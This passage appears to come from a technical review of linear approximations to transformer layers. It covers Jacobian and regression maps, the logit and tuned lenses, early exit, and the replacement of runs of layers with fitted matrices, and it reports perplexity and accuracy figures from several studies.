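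The average Jacobian of f and the least-squares matrix can differ only if f is nonlinear and the inputs are not normally distributed. Suppose the input to SiLU is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. The least-squares line passes through both points and has a slope of 1.00. The average derivative is only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.55, because most inputs are 0, where the derivative is 0.5.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that hidden states also have outliers, a few entries that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the consequence in twelve-layer models of GPT-2's size. On real hidden states, the cosine similarity between the best linear predictor of a layer's update and the average Jacobian of that update was 0.44. On synthetic, normally distributed states with the same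 mean and covariance, it was 0.98. The layers were the same, so the disagreement came mainly from the distribution of the states. Two unrelated matrices of this size would have a similarity near zero, so the two maps have something in common, but 0.44 is too low for one to replace the other.

The gap also depends on how many layers the map covers. Yan and colleagues found that the gap in Qwen3-8B shrank as the starting layer moved closer to the output.

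An average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right average to the zero matrix, although neither shrinks any vector. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the average Jacobian from the middle layer to the last had clearly different singular values from the individual Jacobians.

Unlike a least-squares map, which depends only on the states that the model produces, a Jacobian also includes the response to changes that never occur on real text. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *How to track your tangent space* by training a small adjustment that erased concepts from the readout of an average Jacobian without changing the model's outputs.

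Whether regression or the Jacobian is better depends on the purpose. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* uses the concept of basketball as an example. When the model is thinking about basketball, regression predicts what the final state will contain, including related ideas that later layers usually add. The Jacobian describes what would change if the model thought about basketball very slightly more. The Jacobian is better for reading what a state contains now, but regression is better for replacing layers, because the rest of the model depends on whatever those layers would have added.

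### A separate map for each neighbourhood

Yoo fitted each map to a group of similar tokens, rather than to a single input or to all inputs. For each tested token, Yoo took the 64 tokens with the most similar hidden states and fitted a map from their states to their states one layer later. Yoo then replaced the tested token's state at that later layer with the map's prediction and ran the remaining layers. Yoo tested DistilGPT2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which mix information between tokens without attention.

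The rank correlation between a token's error and the change in the output averaged 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in the Mamba models, and only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the model's behaviour depends most on the part of an update that a local per-token map misses. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a larger disturbance to a state would usually change the output more, whatever its cause.

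Small MLPs had about the same average error as the linear maps (0.43 against 0.41) but changed the output about half as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0019 against 0.0036. Among the tokens with the largest errors, the linear map's error was almost uncorrelated with the change in output (0.06, compared with 0.53 for the MLPs). A threshold on the linear map's error would therefore be a poor way to find the most harmful failures among these tokens.

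These results could look better than they should if each fit included the token it was tested on. Every model has at least 512 entries per hidden state, so a matrix can normally reproduce 64 training pairs exactly, whatever the layer does. If the tested token were among its own 64 neighbours, an unrestricted fit would return its true next state with no error. Yoo does not state whether the fits excluded the tested token. The average error of 0.41 suggests that they did, at least in the comparison with MLPs. But Yoo also found a cosine similarity close to 1 between the true and fitted updates, which is hard to reconcile with errors that large unless the two results came from different settings.

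Leaving the token out would not remove the advantage entirely. Its nearest neighbours are probably often the same word in a similar context, where attention adds similar information. Averaging their next states might therefore give a good prediction. Yoo does not compare the maps with this average or with leaving the state unchanged. A good local fit may show only that similar states stay similar one layer later, which is a much weaker property than linearity and doesn't provide one matrix that could replace the layer.

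### Why exactness does not make layers redundant

Applying SiLU twice to x = 2 gives 1.76 and then 1.50. The frozen slopes are 0.88 and 0.85, and multiplying 2 by their product, 0.75, also gives 1.50. But the second slope depends on the first output, so finding it requires running the first function. A hundred such functions in a row would also reduce to one slope, but finding it would take all hundred steps.

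Likewise, the matrices for a language model can be written down only after running every layer on the text, because that run produces the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors. The reconstruction would be exact for a model of any depth, whether or not all its layers were useful, so it can't show that any layer is unnecessary.

A linear map that holds for a single input can show how the layers build that one prediction. In Qwen 3 14B, Golden found that the strongest output directions for the bridge prompt could be read as related words by about layer 25, and the predicted word "only" became prominent later. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth, but the stable rank of the individual layers' own maps had a large peak near the end. So a late layer can act on many directions in the state it receives even when the output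 depends on only a few directions in the input.

Whether a stretch of layers needs its depth depends more on how much its frozen matrices vary between inputs. If they were nearly the same for many tokens, one fixed matrix could replace the whole stretch. The full model's matrices vary a great deal. As Llama 3.2 3B generated a sentence, even the matrix for the opening token changed with each added word. The matrices could vary much less over a shorter stretch or for certain tokens, and testing that requires applying one matrix to many inputs.

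## Jumping from a middle layer to the final prediction with one matrix

Replacing every remaining layer is the hardest test for a single matrix. The method multiplies one token's hidden state after layer l by a fixed matrix, then converts the result into next-token probabilities the way the model does after its last layer. Researchers call this a shortcut when they use it to save computation, and a lens when they use it to study what the middle layers contain.

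### The logit lens

The simplest lens has no fitted matrix. A language model's last step normalises the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every vocabulary token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this step to the middle layers of GPT-2 and called it the logit lens:

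prediction from layer l = softmax(W_U · Norm(hₗ))

Reading a prediction directly from a middle layer skips all the remaining layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2, predictions from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer predicted "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive".

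The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinate system. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could make the same predictions without this. Every layer could begin by rotating the vector in some arbitrary way, which would lose no information, but applying W_U to a middle state would then produce nonsense. Two features of ordinary transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the state, so leaving the coordinates unchanged is the easiest thing for it to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, also favours many small changes over one large one, since the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for two changes of size 1 but 2² = 4 for one change of size 2.

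The assumption fails in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also compared each vocabulary token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's real output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between these averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was 0.0068 bits between the real outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

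### Fitting a matrix to the final state

Yom Din and colleagues replaced the assumption with a matrix that maps each layer to the last, fitted by least squares. They did this for the 48-layer GPT-2, using the Wikipedia sentences described earlier, and for a 24-layer BERT, which fills in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one.

Their main score, precision at k, is the share of cases where the shortcut's top token is among the full model's k most likely tokens. In GPT-2's early layers, the matrices scored 28–45% at k = 1, 52–74% at k = 5 and 62–82% at k = 10. Decoding the unchanged state scored lower at every layer, by more than 20 points at k = 1 until layer 44. The gap was larger in BERT, where the unchanged state scored close to zero for every k in the first ten layers, while the matrices scored 8–52%.

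In one example, BERT had to predict the hidden word after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in". The matrix gave "time" at layer 4 and "2009" at layer 12, while reading the unchanged state without the matrix gave "fellowship" and "cyclist". The full model predicted "september". A person checked the top five tokens at every layer for 50 sentences and found that 85.4% of the matrix's tokens fitted the sentence grammatically, compared with 52.8% for the unchanged state. A token that fits can still differ from the full model's answer, as "2009" does.

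The scores at k = 10 are less impressive than they look, because the model's top ten often includes a very common token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions on Wikipedia were among the ten most common tokens. A shortcut that ignored its input and always guessed the same common token would therefore get some credit. Yom Din and colleagues compared their matrices with the unchanged state but not with such a fixed guess.

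They repeated the test on GPT-2 models with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The precision curves largely overlapped when plotted against the fraction of layers completed. For example, a matrix recovers the final prediction about as often after 24 layers of the 48-layer model as after six layers of the 12-layer model, which is halfway through each.

### Mixing matrices with real layers

Several short jumps can work better than one jump to the end. In the 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues alternated real layers with matrices that each skipped a few layers. Some of these schedules agreed with the full model more often than running the same number of real layers at the start and then jumping to the end. Choosing the schedule whose matrices had the highest product of R² scores worked well when fewer than half of the layers were real. With more real layers, other schedules did better.

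They also tried early exit, in which the model stops as soon as a prediction looks certain. Their rule stops at a layer if the top token's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than

0.9λ + 0.1 · exp(−4i/N)

where i is the token's position, N is the average input length and λ sets how cautious the rule is. At 95% agreement with the full GPT-2, exits with a matrix saved 3.3 of the 24 layers (13.8%), and exits from the unchanged state saved 1.4 (5.9%). For BERT the savings were 4.8 and 3.5 layers.

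These figures count layers but leave out the computation needed to check whether to exit. A layer of this GPT-2 has about 12.6 million weights, while W_U has about 51 million, 1,024 for each of 50,257 tokens. Decoding a prediction once therefore takes about as many multiplications as four layers. Checking after every layer would take far more computation than the exits save, so a practical system would have to check at only a few layers or use a test of certainty that takes less computation.

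Finally, Yom Din and colleagues replaced only one kind of sublayer with matrices in every layer after l and kept the rest. From about layer 7 on, each of these partial replacements worked better than the single matrix, and replacing attention did the least damage. With every later attention sublayer replaced, the token receives no more context, but the MLPs still process it nonlinearly. The result suggests that for most of these predictions the token had already collected the context it needed. The researchers also raise another possible explanation, that replacing the MLPs may distort the inputs that later attention sublayers rely on, so the model loses the benefit of both.

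The test texts also favoured attention replacement because they were single sentences. In longer prompts, the prediction at a token may depend on much earlier text, as in the name-copying test with Qwen3-8B.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fit their matrices to the model's output probabilities instead of its final state. Their tuned lens applies a matrix and a constant before the usual decoding:

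prediction from layer l = softmax(W_U · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The constant accounts for the later layers' average update, which may be far from zero and which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix corrects for coordinates that change between layers. Training minimises the average KL divergence from the full model's prediction to the lens's prediction. It starts with Aₗ as the identity and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. That is about 65 million tokens in total, compared with the 9,000 that Yom Din and colleagues used.

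The two objectives penalise different errors. Suppose a map returns twice the true final state. The squared error is as large as if it had returned zero, but the final normalisation removes the difference in length, so the prediction is the same as from the true state. Conversely, a small error in a direction that separates two likely tokens can change the top prediction while adding almost nothing to the squared error. A tuned lens uses its capacity for the directions that affect the output, but its vectors need not resemble real final states. This doesn't matter if the vectors are decoded immediately, but it would if more layers had to run on them.

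Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout and was much less biased towards particular tokens. A matrix fitted for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers, with a modest increase in loss. In Pythia-12B, this increase was smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). This pattern fits coordinates that change gradually across layers better than a separate coordinate system for each layer. Lenses fitted to LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, their KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of lenses fitted to Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

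### Tests on newer models

Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, fitted least-squares shortcuts to GPT-2 XL, Phi-3-mini and Llama 2 7B. One full matrix for Phi-3-mini has 9.4 million entries, and a matrix for every layer adds more than 292 million to a model of 3.8 billion parameters. Seshadri therefore also tried a normalisation step followed by a pair of narrow matrices that pass the state through a bottleneck of 16 to 40 numbers. This version had 97% fewer parameters than the full matrix. It was less precise than the full matrix in all three models, but through at least the first half of each model's layers it was more precise than using the state unchanged.

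In late layers, the unchanged state did better than the narrow map's output. This is expected, because that output can vary in at most 40 directions, while a late state already contains most of the final one. Adding the map's output to the state, instead of replacing the state with it, might avoid the problem.

Seshadri kept the sample of 9,000 training sentences, which is small for wider models. The rough overfitting formula given earlier puts the error of a full matrix fitted on 9,000 tokens about 22% above the best possible at GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, and about 84% above it at Llama 2 7B's width of 4,096. With more training data, a full matrix would probably do better on Llama than these results show.

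*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which uses the average Jacobian as its matrix. The tuned lens came closest to the model's own next-token probabilities at every depth. In the first third of the layers, however, its matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector it adds, which is the same for every input. Without that vector, its readings were nearly identical to the logit lens's.

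This affects how to interpret the early guesses that Gupta and colleagues reported after applying tuned lenses to four models, including Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top readings were among the ten most common tokens. Across models, 60–80% of the early top readings had changed by the last layer. The researchers conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses, which later layers refine. To rule out a bias in the lens, they retrained it after cutting the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early reading.

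But a lens with almost no information would give the same pattern. Suppose "the" is the next token 5% of the time and no other token is as common. Without any context, the best prediction gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position. That matches how often "the" occurs, but it also makes "the" the top token every time. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the lens's average probabilities matched the model's. The readings are therefore good evidence that early states contain little linearly readable information about the next token, but much weaker evidence that the model has formed a guess.

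The tuned lens helps even less when the goal is to learn something other than the next token. *LatentLens* (2026) tests it on language models that receive images as a sequence of vectors. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lowered it in the other three.

### Decodable is not the same as computed

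When a lens gives the right answer at layer l, the answer is linearly available in that state, but most of the model's computation may still remain. For example, a matrix can predict "Obama" after "Barack" before any layer has run.

A wrong reading does not prove that the information is missing from the model. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" was about to repeat. At the final "say", the logit lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers. The word had remained readable at its first occurrence, but a lens applied to a different token cannot detect it there.

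*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the logit lens correlational, not causal. Fitting a matrix makes this problem worse, because the fit can use any correlation in the data. Suppose the state at layer l contains a number x that no later layer uses, and that attention later fetches a number y from another token. If x and y have a correlation of 0.9, the best linear map predicts y from x with an R² of 0.81. But changing x would change the map's prediction without affecting the model's output.

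Something similar seems to happen in Claude. One test prompt has the answer "red", which the model can reach by working out that the prompt is about Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively deeper layers. The tuned lens already showed "red" 38% of the way through the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the tuned lens detecting what kind of answer is coming and returning the most likely answer of that kind.

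Researchers can test whether a model has already computed its answer by changing the state and running the remaining layers. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, they can replace the direction for "France" with that for another country, or the direction for "Paris" with that for another capital. If the remaining layers no longer used "France", replacing it would not change the answer. In Claude's middle layers, replacing the intermediate concept changed the answer more often than replacing the answer itself, so later layers were still using the intermediate concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that the two replacements worked about equally well for some prompts.

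Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model ignores. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output when set to their average value, then made the same changes in the model. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is evidence against the extreme case in which the lens relies on information the model doesn't use at all. It doesn't show that the model uses these directions in the same way as the lens, because the researchers changed every position in the text at once, and part of the effect on the model could have come through attention between tokens.

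In their other, stricter experiment, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions at one token in Pythia-160M with values from a different text, then compared how the lens's and the model's probabilities changed. The changes were more similar in direction at later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

If the skipped layers acted like the fitted matrix, their Jacobian would equal that matrix for every input, and so would the average Jacobian. But in the first third of Claude's layers, the directions that the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens assign to the same vocabulary token were nearly at right angles, and they became almost parallel only in the last few layers. Part of the early difference arises because the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens. Even so, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction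 for an intermediate concept such as Mars changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's direction for it, so the directions that best predict the output are evidently not the ones that influence it most.

The Jacobian is an imperfect standard. Mackey and colleagues showed that it can change while the model's outputs on real text stay the same. Experiments that insert states from other real texts depend less on how the model responds to unnatural inputs.

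Gupta and colleagues ran one such experiment without a lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question and, at one layer, replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a prompt about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the replacement was in the early layers, so the later layers must have rebuilt what it needed from the rest of the question. When the replacement was in the later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative".

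In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens did so only after the switch, partly because it ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top choices. After the switch, only the kind of answer was settled, and on the multiple-choice questions the lens's top-ranked option kept changing in later layers.

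## Replacing a run of middle layers with one matrix while the model keeps running

A matrix that replaces middle layers has to do more than a lens, which only has to produce a good prediction. The later layers have to work with the matrix's output, and they use a state for more than predicting the next token. An error at one token can also spread to later tokens through attention. The matrix's task is easier than a lens's in one respect, because attention in the remaining layers can still bring in context and the matrix only has to make up for what the missing layers would have added.

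### Fitting one matrix to a whole run

In *ReplaceMe*, the user chooses how many consecutive layers to remove. For every possible run of that length, the method compares the direction of each token's hidden state before and after the run, then removes the run that changes the direction least on average. When the researchers tried every eight-layer run in Llama 3 8B, the run selected this way was the most accurate choice or close to it.

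Let h′ be the state after attention in the last layer kept before the gap, and m the output of that layer's MLP. The layer normally passes on h′ + m. Let z be the state that the intact model reaches after the run. The method looks for a matrix T such that

h′ + Tm ≈ z

This is the same regression as before, with m as the input and z − h′ as the target, but without an added constant.

The MLP's last step multiplies a widened vector a by a matrix D to produce m, so Tm = (TD)a. Storing TD in place of D completes the replacement.

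Only the MLP's output, m, passes through T. The rest of the residual stream, h′, which contains everything that earlier layers have added, is passed on unchanged. If two tokens have the same m but different h′, T applies the same correction to both, even if the missing layers would have treated them differently. But m is a nonlinear function of h′, so T can use features that no matrix could compute from the hidden state alone.

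A matrix applied to the full state works somewhat better. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed, it lowered *ReplaceMe*'s perplexity from 15.9 to 13.5 but added an extra matrix to the model. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, made the same comparison with least-squares maps in Llama-3.1-8B. The intact model's perplexity on Wikipedia text is 6.2. With seven of the 32 layers removed, perplexity was 21.4 for the full-state matrix and 29.7 for *ReplaceMe*'s. With eleven removed, it was 55 and 133. Accuracy on nine question-answering tests differed by only 0.3 points with seven layers removed and 2.3 points with eleven.

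Much of the benefit comes from correcting the size of individual entries. *ReplaceMe* also fitted a diagonal T, which rescales each entry of m but cannot mix them. This reduced Llama 3 8B's perplexity from 2,217 without any matrix to 89. An unrestricted T reduced it to 21, and a T limited to rotations and reflections reduced it only to 701. Yun and colleagues found a much larger penalty for diagonal matrices, 501 against 21, but they took the diagonal of a matrix they had already fitted, which is worse than fitting a diagonal matrix from the start.

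### What the shortened model can still do

*ReplaceMe* reports accuracy as a share of the intact model's score. This makes the losses look smaller than they are, because random guessing would score 37.5% on average across its six multiple-choice tests, which have two or four options each. The last column below therefore compares only the part of each score above 37.5%.

| Llama model | Share removed | Intact accuracy | Accuracy with matrix | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
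|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 88% | 68% |
| 8B | 25% | 71.2% | 65.4% | 92% | 83% |
| 70B | 25% | 72.8% | 70.4% | 97% | 93% |
| 70B | 37.5% | 72.8% | 66.0% | 91% | 81% |

The largest model loses the least performance when a quarter of its layers are replaced. It also has the most layers to begin with, so many more remain. Because the three models also differ in width and training, the comparison does not show that extra depth makes the larger model easier to shorten.

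Accuracy also depends on the text used to fit the matrix. For Llama 3 8B, a least-squares matrix fitted to chat-style instructions gave an average accuracy of 0.62, while one fitted to web pages gave 0.56, slightly less than removing the layers without a replacement. The web-page matrix still prevented the collapse in perplexity. On a test of science questions, the intact model scored 93%, compared with 89% using a matrix fitted to similar questions and 86% using one fitted to general instructions. A single matrix can therefore replace the layers better for one kind of text than for text in general.

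These scores also understate what a matrix can do, because the matrices were fitted to match hidden states. In a shortened Llama 2 7B, *ReplaceMe* then trained the matrix on ordinary text while keeping every other weight fixed. Perplexity fell from 22.4 to 5.4, close to the 4.9 reached by training the whole shortened model on the same amount of text. The intact model's perplexity was 3.4. So a matrix can preserve predictions fairly well, but matching hidden states does not find that matrix.

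### Removing neighbouring layers costs more than their separate costs

Choosing one run assumes that the best layers to remove are next to each other. Su and colleagues checked this with their exhaustive search over pairs of layers, removing up to six pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, and up to four from Qwen3-14B. They also tried every set of up to three single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, for a total of about 53,000 sets. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text both with the layers skipped and with a *ReplaceMe* matrix in place of each run.

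Let c(i) be the increase in loss from removing pair i alone, and c(i, j) the increase from removing two pairs together. Their interaction is

I(i, j) = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

If I is zero, removing both layers does as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. Most pairs had a positive I, so removing both did more damage than that sum, which is called a super-additive interaction. The interaction was strongest between neighbouring layers and fell roughly exponentially with distance, dropping to about 37% of its value every 2.9 layers in Gemma and every 6.4 in Llama. Beyond about ten layers it was close to zero.

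Interactions between the replacements matter more as more layers are replaced. In Llama, adding up the damage from replacing each pair of layers separately gave an estimate of the total damage that was off by 7% on average for two pairs and 25% for six. In Qwen3-1.7B, the error grew from 21% to 50%.

Removing a single run of layers without replacing them is a poor choice because a run contains as many close neighbours as possible. When four or more pairs were removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs. Removing the best single run instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher, depending on the model and the number of pairs.

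It isn't clear why neighbouring layers interact. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, attribute much of the damage from removing layers to shifted inputs, meaning that later layers receive states unlike those they received in training. Su and colleagues tested this by adding each removed layer's average update back in. The interaction remained, and they concluded that it comes from the lost computation. But adding an average update restores only the mean of the distribution. The states could still vary in the wrong directions or by the wrong amount, so the test rules out only a shift in the mean.

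In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, two pairs a given distance apart interacted more strongly when their updates were more similar. This would make sense if each pair could partly compensate for the loss of the other. The effect was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma.

### Why one matrix favours a single run

Fitting a matrix changes which layers are best to remove. With matrices in place, the best set was usually one long run, or one long run plus a short one. A single run was best for 9 of the 18 combinations of model and number of pairs, and its perplexity was within 5% of the best for 13.

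This is because the matrix is fitted to the run as a whole. Its target is the state after the last removed layer, which already includes the effect of each layer on the next. The matrix can capture any part of that combined effect that is linear in the input. In Llama with six pairs removed, interaction accounted for 57% of the increase in loss without matrices and 28% with them. In Gemma, the share fell only from 66% to 52%.

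Fitting a run of layers as a whole can be more accurate than fitting its layers one by one. Suppose one layer cubes a number and the next takes the cube root, and the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best line for the first layer has a slope of 3.4, and the best line for the second has a slope of 0.26. Together they multiply the input by 0.89. A single line fitted from the first layer's input to the second layer's output has a slope of 1 and no error, although neither layer is linear.

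Bahri and colleagues fit one map per missing layer and multiply neighbouring maps together. The product gives exactly the same output as applying the maps in sequence, but it is generally not the best single matrix for the run. With a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removed, the maps raised average accuracy from 43.3% to 59.1% for one choice of layers, but only from 61.2% to 62.2% for another. In Vicuna-7B, they lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.9% for one choice of layers.

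The table gives the perplexities that Su and colleagues found with eight layers removed. The fourth column shows the results when a matrix replaces the layers that were best to skip, and the fifth shows the results for the run of layers that changes the state's direction least.

| Model | Intact | Best layers to skip | Same layers, with matrices | Run with least change of direction, with a matrix | Best layers to replace |
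|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers) | 26.5 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 32.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 44.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (40 layers) | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

Even with the best choice of layers, replacing eight of them raised perplexity by 62% in Llama and 27% in Qwen3-14B. In all four models, the best replacement increased the loss by 44–56% less than the best removal did. Linear maps therefore recover about half of the loss increase caused by removing layers, and the rest comes from nonlinear computation, missing context or an imperfect fit.

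In Gemma and Qwen3-14B, skipping the best layers to skip and filling the gaps with matrices gave worse perplexity than skipping those layers alone. A smaller error in the states at each gap doesn't guarantee better predictions, particularly when there are several gaps.

All these figures come from Wikipedia text, which Su and colleagues used to choose the layers, fit the matrices and test the result. They also tried a faster search that removes one layer at a time. With eight layers removed from Llama, this search gave a perplexity of 22.6 when they used Wikipedia text throughout and 28.3 when they used conversations for choosing and fitting. Replacing these layers therefore raises perplexity more when the matrix is used on a different kind of text from the one it was fitted on.

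The advantage of replacing a single run may not hold when attention and MLPs are replaced separately. In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the attention sublayers and a quarter of the MLPs from Llama-3.2-3B, replacing each with its own linear map. Average perplexity on three texts was 32.0 when the removed sublayers came from one stretch of the model, worse than the 26.1 for one map across whole layers, but it fell to 24.2 when the sublayers could come from anywhere.

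In the same model, deleting the chosen sublayers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.8 to about 11,200. Adding linear maps only for the deleted MLPs lowered it to 17.0, while adding them only for the deleted attention sublayers left it at about 11,100. A large rise in perplexity after deletion therefore does not show that a sublayer is hard to approximate. Cunegatti and colleagues compared two rules for choosing sublayers in eight settings. In five of them, the rule that did better for deletion was not the one that did better for replacement.

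### Critical early layers

Some layers are too important to remove even on their own. Su and colleagues call a pair of layers critical if skipping it more than doubles perplexity. They found three to five critical pairs in each model, usually at the beginning, and every best set kept all of them. Critical pairs interact negatively, meaning that removing two does far less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because removing one already ruins the predictions and removing another cannot make them much worse.

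Early layers can be hard to replace for several reasons. One applies only to *ReplaceMe*, whose matrix adjusts the output of the MLP before the run, because a run that starts at the first layer has no earlier MLP. Early layers can also be too nonlinear for a linear map to approximate well. Salfati's linear fits for Mistral 7B were poor in the first layer and still predicted only 45% of the variance in the sixth layer's update.

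Early layers may also set up something the whole model relies on. In many models, the first token's hidden state acquires a few extremely large entries, and later attention heads put much of their weight on that token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that these entries make the state nearly constant across layers, so it works like an extra set of parameters. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the entries in Llama 3 8B to the first layer's MLP. When the researchers removed that MLP's contribution to the first token, later heads no longer concentrated on that token.

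Skipping the first layer would have the same effect on every later layer. This could explain why some early layers are critical, but neither study tested whether restoring the large entries would make a model with its early layers removed work again. This effect also wouldn't explain every critical pair, since a single layer can create the large entries by itself.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers and found that removing some of Qwen's early ones had little effect, so an early position does not by itself make a layer critical. In GPT-2, Salfati damaged one sublayer at a time by rounding its weights to two bits. Damage to attention changed the predictions most in the first layer, with a KL divergence of 4.7. The divergence fell to between 0.09 and 0.26 in the sixth to tenth layers, then rose to 0.80 in the last. Late layers are therefore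 not always the safest to disturb, even though they are often closer to linear.

### Why several replacements can fail together

Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B, which has 218 million parameters, with a low-rank map that has 6.3 million. But the last layer is a favourable place for this test, because its update was far closer to linear than that of the twenty-sixth layer, where R² was 0.64, and because no later layer uses its output.

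When Salfati replaced five layers one after another, perplexity rose by 151, and the R² of the successive fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. He gives two causes. The first is accumulated error. Let e₁ be the error in the state after the first replacement, A the matrix that replaces the next layer, and e₂ the error A would make if its input were correct. The error after both replacements is

e = Ae₁ + e₂

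Since A includes the identity, it passes on most of e₁ and adds e₂. Each further replacement does the same. Even if the errors were unrelated and A preserved their size, five equal errors would add up to about five times the squared error of one.

The second cause is that each replacement changes the inputs to later layers. A matrix that fits a later layer well on the intact model's states may fit it less well on these altered states. The remaining original layers also receive unfamiliar inputs, and because they are nonlinear, their outputs may not change in proportion to the error.

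Salfati's experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it may exaggerate both. He doesn't state which five layers he replaced. If they were in Mistral, an R² of 0.60 would be normal for many of its layers even with correct inputs. Overfitting to his small calibration set probably also caused part of the error on new text.

*ReplaceMe* found no such collapse when it replaced eight layers with one, two, four or eight matrices, using far more text. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, perplexity was 9.9 with one matrix, 5.9 with four and 6.0 with eight. In Llama 3 8B, it was 21.2 with one, 16.1 with four and 38.0 with eight. These results show that several replacements can work together, and that replacing a few shorter runs can be better than replacing one long run when the method chooses layers by how much they change the hidden state's direction. They don't isolate the effect of accumulated error, because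 the number of matrices also affects which layers the method removes.

Su and colleagues tested more directly whether correcting for shifted inputs helps. After replacing one run of layers, they fitted the next matrix using inputs from the altered model instead of the intact one. In the first version, they fitted it to predict the intact model's states, so it also had to undo earlier errors. This raised perplexity by 1–16% in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama. In the second version, they fitted it to predict what the missing layers would have produced from the altered inputs. This lowered perplexity by about 5% in Qwen3-1.7B and changed it by at most 1.5% in Llama.

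Refitting would have helped much more if the main problem were that the matrices didn't suit their new inputs. It cannot restore information that an earlier replacement lost, and it doesn't adapt the remaining original layers to the altered states they receive. Su and colleagues also found that summing the performance losses from replacing individual pairs predicted the combined loss well for two pairs but poorly for six.

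### Redundant for one task and necessary for another

Layers that are nearly redundant for predicting Wikipedia text can be essential for answering questions. Su and colleagues showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4%. It scored 27.0% after they replaced the eight layers that their one-at-a-time search chose for low perplexity, but 67.6% when they instead chose eight layers using a separate set of MMLU questions.

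In Qwen3-14B, with ten of the 40 layers replaced, MMLU accuracy was 24.7% when the layers were chosen for low perplexity on Wikipedia text and 75.1% when they were chosen for MMLU, against 80.8% for the intact model. The models chosen for low perplexity still put most of their probability on the four answer letters, so their low scores were not just a failure to follow the answer format. The search for low perplexity had replaced middle layers that matter little for Wikipedia text but a lot for these questions. Across the four models, choosing layers for MMLU gave 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of choosing them for Wikipedia text.

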